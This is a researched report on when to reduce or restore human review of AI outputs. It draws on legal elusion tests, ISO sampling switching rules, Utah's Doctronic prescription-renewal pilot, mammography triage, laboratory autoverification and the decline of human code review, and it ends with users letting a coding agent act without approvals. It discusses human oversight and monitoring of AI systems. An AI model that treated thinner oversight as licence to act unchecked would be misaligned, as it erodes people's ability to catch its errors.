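Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to screen documents for a lawsuit. Each side may have to hand over documents that are responsive, meaning relevant to the other side's request. The software scores the documents, and lawyers may never see those with low scores. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the elusion test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of the sample that is responsive gives an estimate of how many responsive documents the process missed.

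Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a software manual, shows how to run the test. The user selects untagged documents that score below the threshold, for example 70, and draws a random sample whose size depends on the desired confidence level and margin of error. The score determines which documents are in the discarded pile, but not which of them end up in the sample.

Suppose lawyers have found 20,000 responsive documents and discarded 500,000 others unread. A random sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 15 responsive ones, or 1%, which suggests that about 5,000 of all the discarded documents are responsive. The search appears to have found 20,000 of 25,000 responsive documents, or 80%. If it had found only 5,000, the same 1% would mean that it had missed about half.

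The test doesn't cover the lawyers' own mistakes. If they had read another 3,000 responsive documents and wrongly rejected them, the true total would be 28,000 and the search would have found only 71%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test can overestimate success when used alone, and recommends sampling reviewed documents too. An organisation that uses AI also needs to sample both reviewed and unreviewed outputs, because its reviewers can make mistakes too.

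### The minimum amount of review

An organisation that wants to know its error rate can't reduce its review share to zero, however good its model is. The minimum depends on the error rate it needs to rule out, how quickly it needs the answer and how many outputs it produces. With 7,000 unreviewed outputs a week and auditors who miss nothing, the minimum audit over 13 weeks would be:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Share of unreviewed outputs |
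|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 33% |

The rate of serious errors may be much lower than the overall error rate. If one error in 20 is serious, the 350 weekly cases will contain about five errors a week but only one serious error a month. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* combined 14 studies of cervical screening and found that rapid review turned up an additional abnormality in 0.18% of slides but a high-grade lesion in only 0.02%. Ruling out a serious error rate of 0.02% would take 15,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors.

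Small organisations have to check a larger minimum share of their outputs because the number of cases they need hardly depends on how many outputs they produce. A clinic that releases 200 AI outputs a week would have to check every one for 15 weeks to show an error rate below 0.1%. If the model or the incoming cases changed in that time, the earlier results might no longer apply, and the clinic would have to start again.

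## Deciding when to reduce review and when to restore it

Even if an audit shows that a category of outputs contains few errors, someone still has to decide how good a record justifies less review and when to restore it. Inspectors of manufactured goods use written rules to make the same decision.

### Switching rules for factory goods

Factories ship goods in batches called lots. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The rules for changing the amount of inspection are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard whose third edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspection starts at a normal level. It becomes tightened, with a stricter test, when quality gets worse, and it can become reduced, with a smaller sample, when quality stays good. SQC Online's *Switching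 Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling* list these triggers:

| Current level | Trigger | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular | Normal |
| Normal | Two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five consecutive lots pass | Normal |
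| Tightened | Five lots fail | Inspection stops until the producer fixes the process |

Neither guide names the edition it follows, so anyone copying the exact numbers should check them against the 2026 edition. That edition keeps all three levels and adds skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots.

The switching score measures an unbroken run of good lots. Under the simplest plans, each accepted lot adds two points and a failed lot resets the score to zero, so 15 lots in a row must pass before inspection can be reduced. After that, a single failed lot ends the reduction.

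As an invented example, suppose an organisation checks 50 of each week's unreviewed outputs and passes the week if at most one is wrong. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a week passes 97% of the time, and the chance of 15 passes in a row is 67%. If 2% are wrong, a week still passes 74% of the time, but the chance of 15 passes in a row is only 1%. A long run of passes is therefore much stronger evidence that the error rate is low than a single pass, which is weak evidence.

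This works only if the inspectors are reliable. If they catch half the errors, a system that gets 2% of its outputs wrong appears to get 1% wrong, and its chance of passing 15 weeks in a row rises from 1% to about 25%. The 2026 edition includes a clause on inspection errors.

The rules also assume a stable process. ISO intends them for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and requires separate inspection of each process if there are several. For AI outputs, a new model version or a new category of case is a new process. Applying the rules to AI outputs is plausible, since the previous edition, ISO (1999), listed records and administrative procedures among the things inspectors could sample.

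The standard makes tightened inspection automatic but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of the responsible authority. This would be a good rule for organisations that review AI outputs. But while a buyer can refuse a bad lot of bolts before anyone uses them, AI outputs released without review have already taken effect by the time review is restored, so restoring it protects only the people whose cases come later.

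### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

Utah has planned this kind of reduction for medical decisions. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*).

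A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

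Under part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B, review falls in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after release.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

Other accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, describes a first phase of 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so this version would require at least 2,250 reviews. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires it to check all of them.

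The pilot seems to have stayed in its first phase longer than a count of 250 patients might suggest. It was still there after seven months, and in October 2026 *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, described physicians as still approving every recommended renewal. The original 12-month term ended that month, though the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. So far, the pilot has produced evidence about full review but none about reduced review.

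### Why a disagreement is not an error

The state published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | 655 | Agreed (91%) |
| | 65 | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result (9%) |
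| Escalated to a physician (28%) | 193 | Agreed (69%) |
| | 87 | Found the escalation overcautious (31%) |

The 65 disputed renewals should not all be counted as errors, because a physician who asks for a blood test may be right or may be more cautious than most colleagues. When a second physician reviewed these cases, they usually disagreed with the first. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither would approve. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

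However, the check behind the 97% could only raise the rate of agreement, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. If a second physician had also reread the 655 undisputed renewals and questioned a hypothetical 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more doubtful cases.

Agreement can also hide errors. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing record doesn't reliably show recent kidney tests or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the information doesn't show it, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the case counts as a success. The physicians also worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

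A more useful measure would account for both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how serious those disagreements are. Doctronic rated its early disagreements for medical risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* puts the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the cases where physicians objected, but the ratings don't cover errors the physicians missed. None of the agreement's listed benchmarks measures the share of errors that physicians catch.

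### The medical board's demand for suspension

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

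The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. It added that the system would have to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks.

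This was a reasonable answer to the claim that patients were in danger that week, provided the physicians were catching the errors. It was a weaker answer to the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a physician's judgement. Full review in the first phase can't show that the later phases are safe unless the state knows how many errors the physicians are catching.

The state's decision about medical records has the same problem. In its May memorandum, the policy office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or offer a video appointment instead. It recommended encouraging this but not requiring it, partly because a physician already reviewed every renewal in the first phase. That reason no longer applies once the second phase begins, so the state should reconsider the decision before then.

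The office accepted some of the criticism. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and related drugs from the list. For three drugs that reduce blood clotting, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and sending any worrying answer to a physician. It also wanted to delete a clause saying that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

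Critics outside Utah have raised related problems. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal isn't a low-risk administrative task, because a patient's condition may have changed or laboratory tests may be overdue. The letter's sources include *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program* (2026), a New England Journal of Medicine article by Sara Gerke and colleagues. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), found the contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI injures someone. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

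Waiting for a physician can also harm patients, which is an argument for less review. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and some of these people may stop because they can't get an appointment. But about three months into the pilot, the policy office acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, so it couldn't weigh them against the risks.

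### Later pilots with different rules

Some of Utah's later agreements deal with weaknesses in the first. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of some psychiatric medicines. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the company must reach more than 98% agreement with clinicians on its first 250 requests, and 99% on the next 1,000, before it can move to sampling. Doctronic's agreement uses agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's test, and so would its 97% rate after second opinions, although the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way.

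Setting a pass mark in advance prevents officials from deciding afterwards that whatever result they got was good enough. A system can still pass or fail by chance. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, it can have at most four disagreements. A system whose true rate of agreement is 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 99% would fail about 11% of the time.

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises. August AI will authorise refills, Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. August AI and Expect Fitness need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit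 In One State* (2026). Nolla met the medical board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

Nolla's first stage, in which a physician reviews each prescription before release, covers only 100 patients. Reports differ about the later stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes daily reviews after release in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third, while HealthDay describes weekly reviews followed by monthly checks of at least 10%. A hundred patients would be far too few for a blood thinner, but a shorter first stage is easier to defend here because the pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

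Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. If the FDA continues not to intervene, the state's stages will be the main check on these systems.

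### What 250 patients can show

Reviewing 250 patients is a good way to find frequent faults, such as software that misreads labels or asks the wrong questions. It is a poor way to find rare ones:

| Patients affected by the problem | Chance that 250 patients include one | Chance that 1,250 patients include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

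A problem affecting one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250 patients, yet it would affect 100 people if 100,000 eventually used such a system. If reviewers found no problems and missed none, the second phase would lower the rule-of-three upper limit on the problem rate from 1.2% to about 0.24%. However, the reviews in that phase take place after the pharmacy has the prescription.

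There is much less evidence about individual drugs. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients average fewer than two per drug, and most will be renewing common drugs. Suppose 2% of patients ask for a blood thinner. The first phase would then include only five of them, and even if all five renewals were right, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. A phase of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug would have been much more informative.

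Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The physicians therefore review more than 250 decisions, but several renewals for one patient share the same medical history and aren't independent evidence. Physicians who review a renewal before release also can't see what happens to the patient months later. Finding slow harms, such as the outdated treatment the board warned about, requires following up with patients.

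### When the system or the cases change

All these figures describe the system and patients during the trial period. An earlier record can become out of date through drift, which is change over time in the incoming cases, the model or the standard of correctness.

The cases may change because early users differ from later ones. The policy office acknowledges in its memorandum an unknown self-selection bias among Doctronic's users. If the first 250 are mostly younger people who are comfortable with technology, their results are weak evidence about an 85-year-old on nine medicines.

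A rule change can change what counts as an error. For example, once the proposed bleeding questions apply, renewing a blood thinner without asking them is an error, even if the same renewal was acceptable in March.

Doctronic's model is also likely to change. The agreement provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly updating its safety parameters. Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. This might spare many patients an unnecessary delay, but it would also move the borderline cases, where errors are most likely, from physicians to the AI. The state's policy office says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

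Part 3C lists no event that would return the pilot to an earlier phase. The state can require more review or end the pilot, but only if an official notices a problem and decides to act. Under the factory rules, one failed lot is enough to bring back more inspection.

An organisation can run a regression test on past cases rather than repeat its whole trial after every update. Experts need to judge only the cases where the old and new versions give different answers, because an identical answer is as right or wrong as it was before.

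Change in error rate = (newly wrong answers − newly right answers) ÷ cases tested

Suppose the old and new versions differ on 150 of 5,000 past cases. Experts review those 150 and find that only the new version is right in 90, only the old one is right in 50, and both are wrong in 10. The error rate has fallen by (90 − 50) ÷ 5,000, or 0.8 percentage points. At five minutes a case, reviewing the 150 takes 12.5 hours, while reviewing all 5,000 would take more than 400.

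The experts should also check whether any of the 50 negative flips is dangerous. The comparison suits decisions such as "renew" or "escalate". It is harder to use for letters, because two versions will rarely produce identical text and someone has to decide whether the differences matter. Past cases can't show how the new version handles new kinds of case, so a period of full review should follow the comparison.

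Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling their customers. A contract can require notice, and the organisation can run a fixed set of test cases every week to look for unexplained changes in the answers.

### A policy for the hospital's routine replies

The hospital in the earlier example has clinicians read all 2,000 draft replies to patients each week. Suppose its software can pick out 600 that deal only with parking, directions and visiting hours, and the hospital wants clinicians to stop reading each of these before release. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

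Any reduction in review should apply only to these 600 replies. Clinicians should keep reading the other 1,400, because a good record on parking questions doesn't show that the software can answer questions about chest pain. The worst error in the routine category would be a medical question that the software misclassified as routine. The hospital should count every such case as serious, even if the reply is polite and accurate about parking.

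The hospital then sets its criteria before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require 95% confidence that fewer than one routine reply in 1,000 contains a serious error. If clinicians caught every serious error, they would need to review 3,000 replies without finding one. If planted errors show that they catch only 60%, they would need to review 5,000, which is a little over eight weeks of replies. At a catch rate of 90%, it would take less than six weeks. Clinicians are already reading all the replies during this period, so most of the evidence takes no extra work to collect.

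The criteria should also limit the number of attempts. If the team can restart the count after every serious error, even a bad system will eventually pass. After a failure, the hospital should require a specific fix before a new trial begins.

If the replies pass, clinicians could spend another four weeks reading each week's 600 replies on the day they are sent, so a patient given the wrong directions can still get a correction the same day. After that, they could audit a random 10%. Reading every reply takes 20 hours a week at two minutes each. Auditing 60 from scratch takes four hours at four minutes each, so the hospital would save 16 hours a week.

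It should write down in advance what would restore review:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error, from the audit or a complaint | Clinicians read every routine reply before release from that day |
| Five or more ordinary errors in four weeks of audits (240 replies) | The same, until someone has found and fixed the cause |
| A new model version or prompt | The same, until the new version has passed a comparison and a fresh trial |
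| A sudden change in the number or subjects of messages | A larger audit that week |
| A fall in the catch rate on planted errors | A larger audit, and a new calculation of what the record shows |
| A third restoration within a year | Staff write these replies themselves |

The second trigger has to allow for chance. If 0.5% of routine replies contain an ordinary error, the audit will find five or more in four weeks less than 1% of the time. If the rate rises to 3%, it will find that many about 85% of the time. The trigger for serious errors needs no such allowance, because a few weeks of unnecessary reading is much less harmful than a missed heart attack.

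To restore review, the hospital has to be able to find 20 hours of clinicians' time a week at short notice, and it can't if it has cut those posts or filled the time with other work. Clinicians who no longer read replies may get out of practice, so it makes sense to rotate the audit among them. If too few clinicians are available on the day of a trigger, the replies should wait, or staff should write them themselves.

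The manager whose budget gains the 16 hours can propose the reduction but shouldn't approve it. The hospital's patient-safety lead could make that decision instead, because they don't benefit from the saving and can ask for the raw audit results. Restoring review should need less authority than reducing it. Any clinician who finds a serious error in an audit should be able to restore full review immediately, without the manager's approval.

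## What has happened to review volume in practice

The hospital's plan for routine replies is invented, but organisations in several fields have cut the share of work that people check, and some have published the results. The most useful figures show whether reviewers' total work fell, what reduced it, and how many errors got through. Some also show whether reviewers' corrections helped reduce it.

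### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes scores of 1 to 9 as low or intermediate risk.

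*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the work of reading mammograms fell by 44%. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. A 44% fall from two readings per mammogram leaves an average of 1.12, so about one in eight got a second reading.

Radiologists also found more cancers with AI support, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. To estimate how many they missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some interval cancers grow after the screening and so were not missed, but random assignment should make the number of these about the same in both groups.

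*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In an ordinary trial, that would leave open whether the two methods are equally good, because a trial with too few participants can miss a real difference.

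MASAI therefore used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the existing one by more than a limit set in advance. The researchers set that limit at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20 between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion.

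It passed narrowly. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would be about 32 extra cases per 100,000 women. With a limit of 15%, the same data would have failed the test. Choosing the limit means judging how much harm the saved work would justify, and an organisation that cuts its own review has to make the same judgement.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The improvement in detection is significant, but about two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Finding the extra cancers would be of doubtful benefit if they would never have harmed anyone, but the expert panel considers this unlikely because most were small invasive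 tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The last women joined the trial in December 2022, but the interval cancer results needed for a full answer did not appear until January 2026. In the meantime, the researchers relied on an interim safety check of the first 80,033 participants. Sánchez reports that radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, which was enough to show that detection had not declined.

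The radiologists' decisions probably didn't contribute to the reduction in reading work. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, the version named in an earlier analysis of the trial, so the software seems to have stayed the same. The work fell once, when the triage rule replaced double reading, and nothing in the design would make it fall further. The trial also can't show whether the triage rule would have been safe without the software's help with detection, because radiologists in the AI group had both.

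### Laboratory results released by rule

Clinical laboratories have reduced review over a much longer period. When an analyser measures a blood sample, software can apply rules to the result and either release it to the patient's record or hold it for a technologist. Laboratories call this autoverification. The rules are usually much simpler than an AI model, but the decision to release or review is the same.

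*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) describes how the University of Iowa's hospital raised the share of chemistry results that software released automatically from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. Technologists went from checking 60% of results to 0.5%. Staff achieved this by writing more detailed rules for when to hold a result, such as when the analyser reports a fault or the value is physiologically impossible. One rule compares albumin with total protein. Albumin is part of the total, so a higher albumin figure usually means the analyser drew in a bubble or too little of the sample.

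Few AI outputs allow such checks. A blood result has to agree with the patient's other results and with basic chemistry, whereas a draft letter can be internally consistent and still wrong. The release rate also doesn't show how many wrong results went out.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*. Strict rules at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai held about half of all reports for review, so the laboratory set new limits from the spread of values in 113,956 past reports, generally aiming for no single rule to hold more than 10% of reports. Experts from 20 hospitals then judged a random sample of 20,996 reports, and the researchers applied the old and new rules to the same sample.

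| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports held for a person | 10,602 | 5,485 |
| Reports released automatically | 10,394 | 15,511 |
| Released reports that experts would have held | 203 | 442 |
| Share of reports needing a hold that the rules held | 89% | 76% |
| Overall agreement with the experts | 56% | 78% |

The new system almost halved the number of reports that people had to check, and more than doubled the number released without review that experts would have held. Zhu and colleagues call its effectiveness comparable, and its overall agreement with the experts did improve, but only because it held fewer reports needlessly. The laboratory avoids about 21 reviews for each additional report that experts would have held but the system releases. This trade-off may be worthwhile, since a report that an expert would have held isn't necessarily wrong, but the overall agreement figure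 doesn't show it.

A cap on how many reports a rule may hold for review also restricts the workload, however many errors the rule would catch. The limits came from the distribution of past results, not directly from technologists' corrections.

### Using past reviews to change the rules

Past reviews did help justify a change in how the Iowa hospital handles blood counts. One rule there held a sample whenever the analyser's estimate of immature granulocytes, a kind of young white blood cell, reached 2%. Starks, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification*, found that this rule alone sent 804 samples to technologists in one month, and 570 of them had an estimate below 5%. Checks of those 570 found some potentially serious cells, but only in patients doctors were already following for blood problems. The laboratory raised the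 threshold to 5%.

This is good evidence that the old threshold caught little that was new, though it can't rule out rare cases. By the rule of three, if 570 samples contain no new finding, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The laboratory expected 6,840 such samples a year, so up to 36 of them could contain a finding doctors didn't already know about. The true limit is probably higher, because some patients gave several samples, which aren't independent.

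After the laboratory changed its review threshold, the share of full blood counts released automatically rose from 87.8% to 93.5%. Starks and colleagues estimate that this avoids about 14,500 reviews a year, or roughly 2,400 hours at ten minutes each. The laboratory had also switched to a better method of counting platelets, so the increase can't all be due to the new threshold. The study had no control group, and after the change technologists no longer saw the samples that could have shown the threshold was too high.

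Reviewers' findings can also increase the amount of review. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory where manual checks found results that the software should not have released, so staff tightened the limits. This is the right response when too much is going out unchecked, but it can increase the laboratory's workload.

Small checks can miss such problems. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, adjustments raised the rate of automatic release from 75.2% to 77.8%. Staff checked 151 released results during the trial phase and found no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still have been as high as 2%.

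A rule can also stop working without anyone changing it. Titus (2022) reports on the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 specimens a day. Its software was supposed to hold certain results when red blood cells had burst in the sample, since this distorts the measurement. After the laboratory installed a new instrument, a technician noticed that the software had released one such result. The instrument was sending a different warning message, which the software didn't recognise, so the rule had stopped working for three tests.

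The laboratory's automatic release figures would not have revealed this, because a rule that fails to hold results raises the release rate. Darci Block, the laboratory's co-director, said that staff had not run enough real samples through the whole system after the change, partly because of staff turnover and COVID-19. The laboratory has since written a procedure for deciding which changes need a simulated test and which need a real one.

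### Document review in litigation

In litigation, reviewers' decisions retrain the software directly. The usual method is continuous active learning, which Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman evaluated for legal document review in 2014. It works as follows:

1. Lawyers read some documents and mark each one as responsive or not.
2. The software learns from their decisions and ranks the unread documents.
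3. Lawyers read the documents at the top of the ranking.
4. The software retrains on the new decisions and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. Lawyers stop when they have probably reached their target for recall, the share of all responsive documents that they find, or when further reading turns up too few to be worth the cost.

The saving comes from the order in which lawyers read the documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive. Lawyers who read in random order have to read about 80,000 documents to find 80% of the responsive ones. If the ranking puts most of the responsive documents near the top, they might find as many in the first 5,000.

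The evidence for software-assisted review goes back to a set of 2009 tests on 569,034 emails, in which the typical topic had only about six responsive emails per 1,000. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that recall in these tests ranged from 69.2% to 86.5%, and that at least two-thirds of the emails each search identified were responsive.

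Language models now compete with this method. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two Relativity products, using 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgments, the generative AI tool had a recall of 88%, compared with 64% for the active learning tool.

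Cormack and Grossman argue that this comparison was unfair. The active learning result counted only documents that contract lawyers had also accepted, while the generative AI result had no such filter. When the lawyers made the final decision in both cases, recall was 64% with active learning and 59.5% with generative AI. When the tools decided alone, recall was 97% with active learning and 88% with generative AI.

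The two active learning figures also show that nearly all the losses happened during human review. Of the 73 documents the expert considered responsive, the software showed the lawyers about 71, and the lawyers accepted 47. A better ranking could therefore have recovered only about two documents.

Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so the lawyers weren't necessarily careless. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement as the number of documents both judges mark as responsive divided by the number at least one marks as responsive. The lawyers and the expert scored 0.32. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35, and a single expert who judged the same documents twice scored between 0.60 and 0.81.

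Active learning saved little reading in this case, since the lawyers read 34,409 documents (76% of the collection) in the first round. In a later variant, the lawyers judge a sample of only 2,000 documents, about 4% of the collection, and the software classifies the rest. Cormack and Grossman found that this variant did about as well as the generative AI tool. Its agreement with the expert (a score of 0.36) was slightly higher than that of the lawyers who trained it. The generative AI tool scored 0.42 on this measure at its strict setting and 0.28 at its liberal one.

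Cormack and Grossman tested their own method on a single case. The estimates are also imprecise because the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents. For example, the estimated recall was 64%, but the true recall could be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

### Why a finite collection is an easier case

The documents in a lawsuit form a fixed collection, so each responsive document that lawyers find leaves one fewer to find. When the highest-ranked documents still to be reviewed are no longer responsive, few responsive ones probably remain. An organisation that releases AI outputs every week never reaches this point, because each week's outputs contain new errors.

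Lawyers can also run an elusion test on the discarded documents before they hand anything over, and resume reading if the test finds too many responsive ones. But in a continuing stream, wrong outputs have usually taken effect by the time an audit finds them.

The two tasks also differ in how much an organisation may miss. Courts accept an incomplete search if finding the last documents would cost more than they are worth, so a legal team may stop after finding 80% of the relevant documents. A hospital couldn't reasonably stop after finding 80% of its wrong doses.

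Even with a fixed collection, learning from decisions doesn't make the remaining work small, because the amount of reading under continuous active learning depends mainly on the number of responsive documents. The 45,004 documents came from a collection of 1.4 million, and Cormack and Grossman estimate that reading the whole collection could take at least ten times the effort if the same share were responsive.

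### Code that fewer people read

In software development, the volume of work grew faster than the number of reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each developer was producing 2.09 times as many changes as before, and total volume was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

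Over the study period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes at the start:

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
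| With a written comment from a person | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many went through without human review. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

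The steady reversal rate mentioned earlier is only mildly reassuring, because reversals per developer still went up about 1.4 times, though more slowly than total output. The company also merged about the same share of changes as before, and He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them.

Nothing in the study suggests that reviewers' corrections reduced the need for review. The company lowered the share of review done by humans by adding AI reviewers and, towards the end, by letting software approve some changes. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

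Public code shows a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate stayed about the same after coding agents arrived. For AI-written changes, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

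In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes in their collection of public projects got no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did take place. People who took part were often telling an agent what to do next rather than judging its work, so a project that counts every human comment as a review would overstate how much oversight it has.

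Review may also be lightest when the author knows the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the changes people made with AI came from contributors who owned none of the code they changed, and that projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny than core members' AI-assisted changes. When people worked without AI, contributors who didn't own the code waited longer for approval than core members did.

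### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

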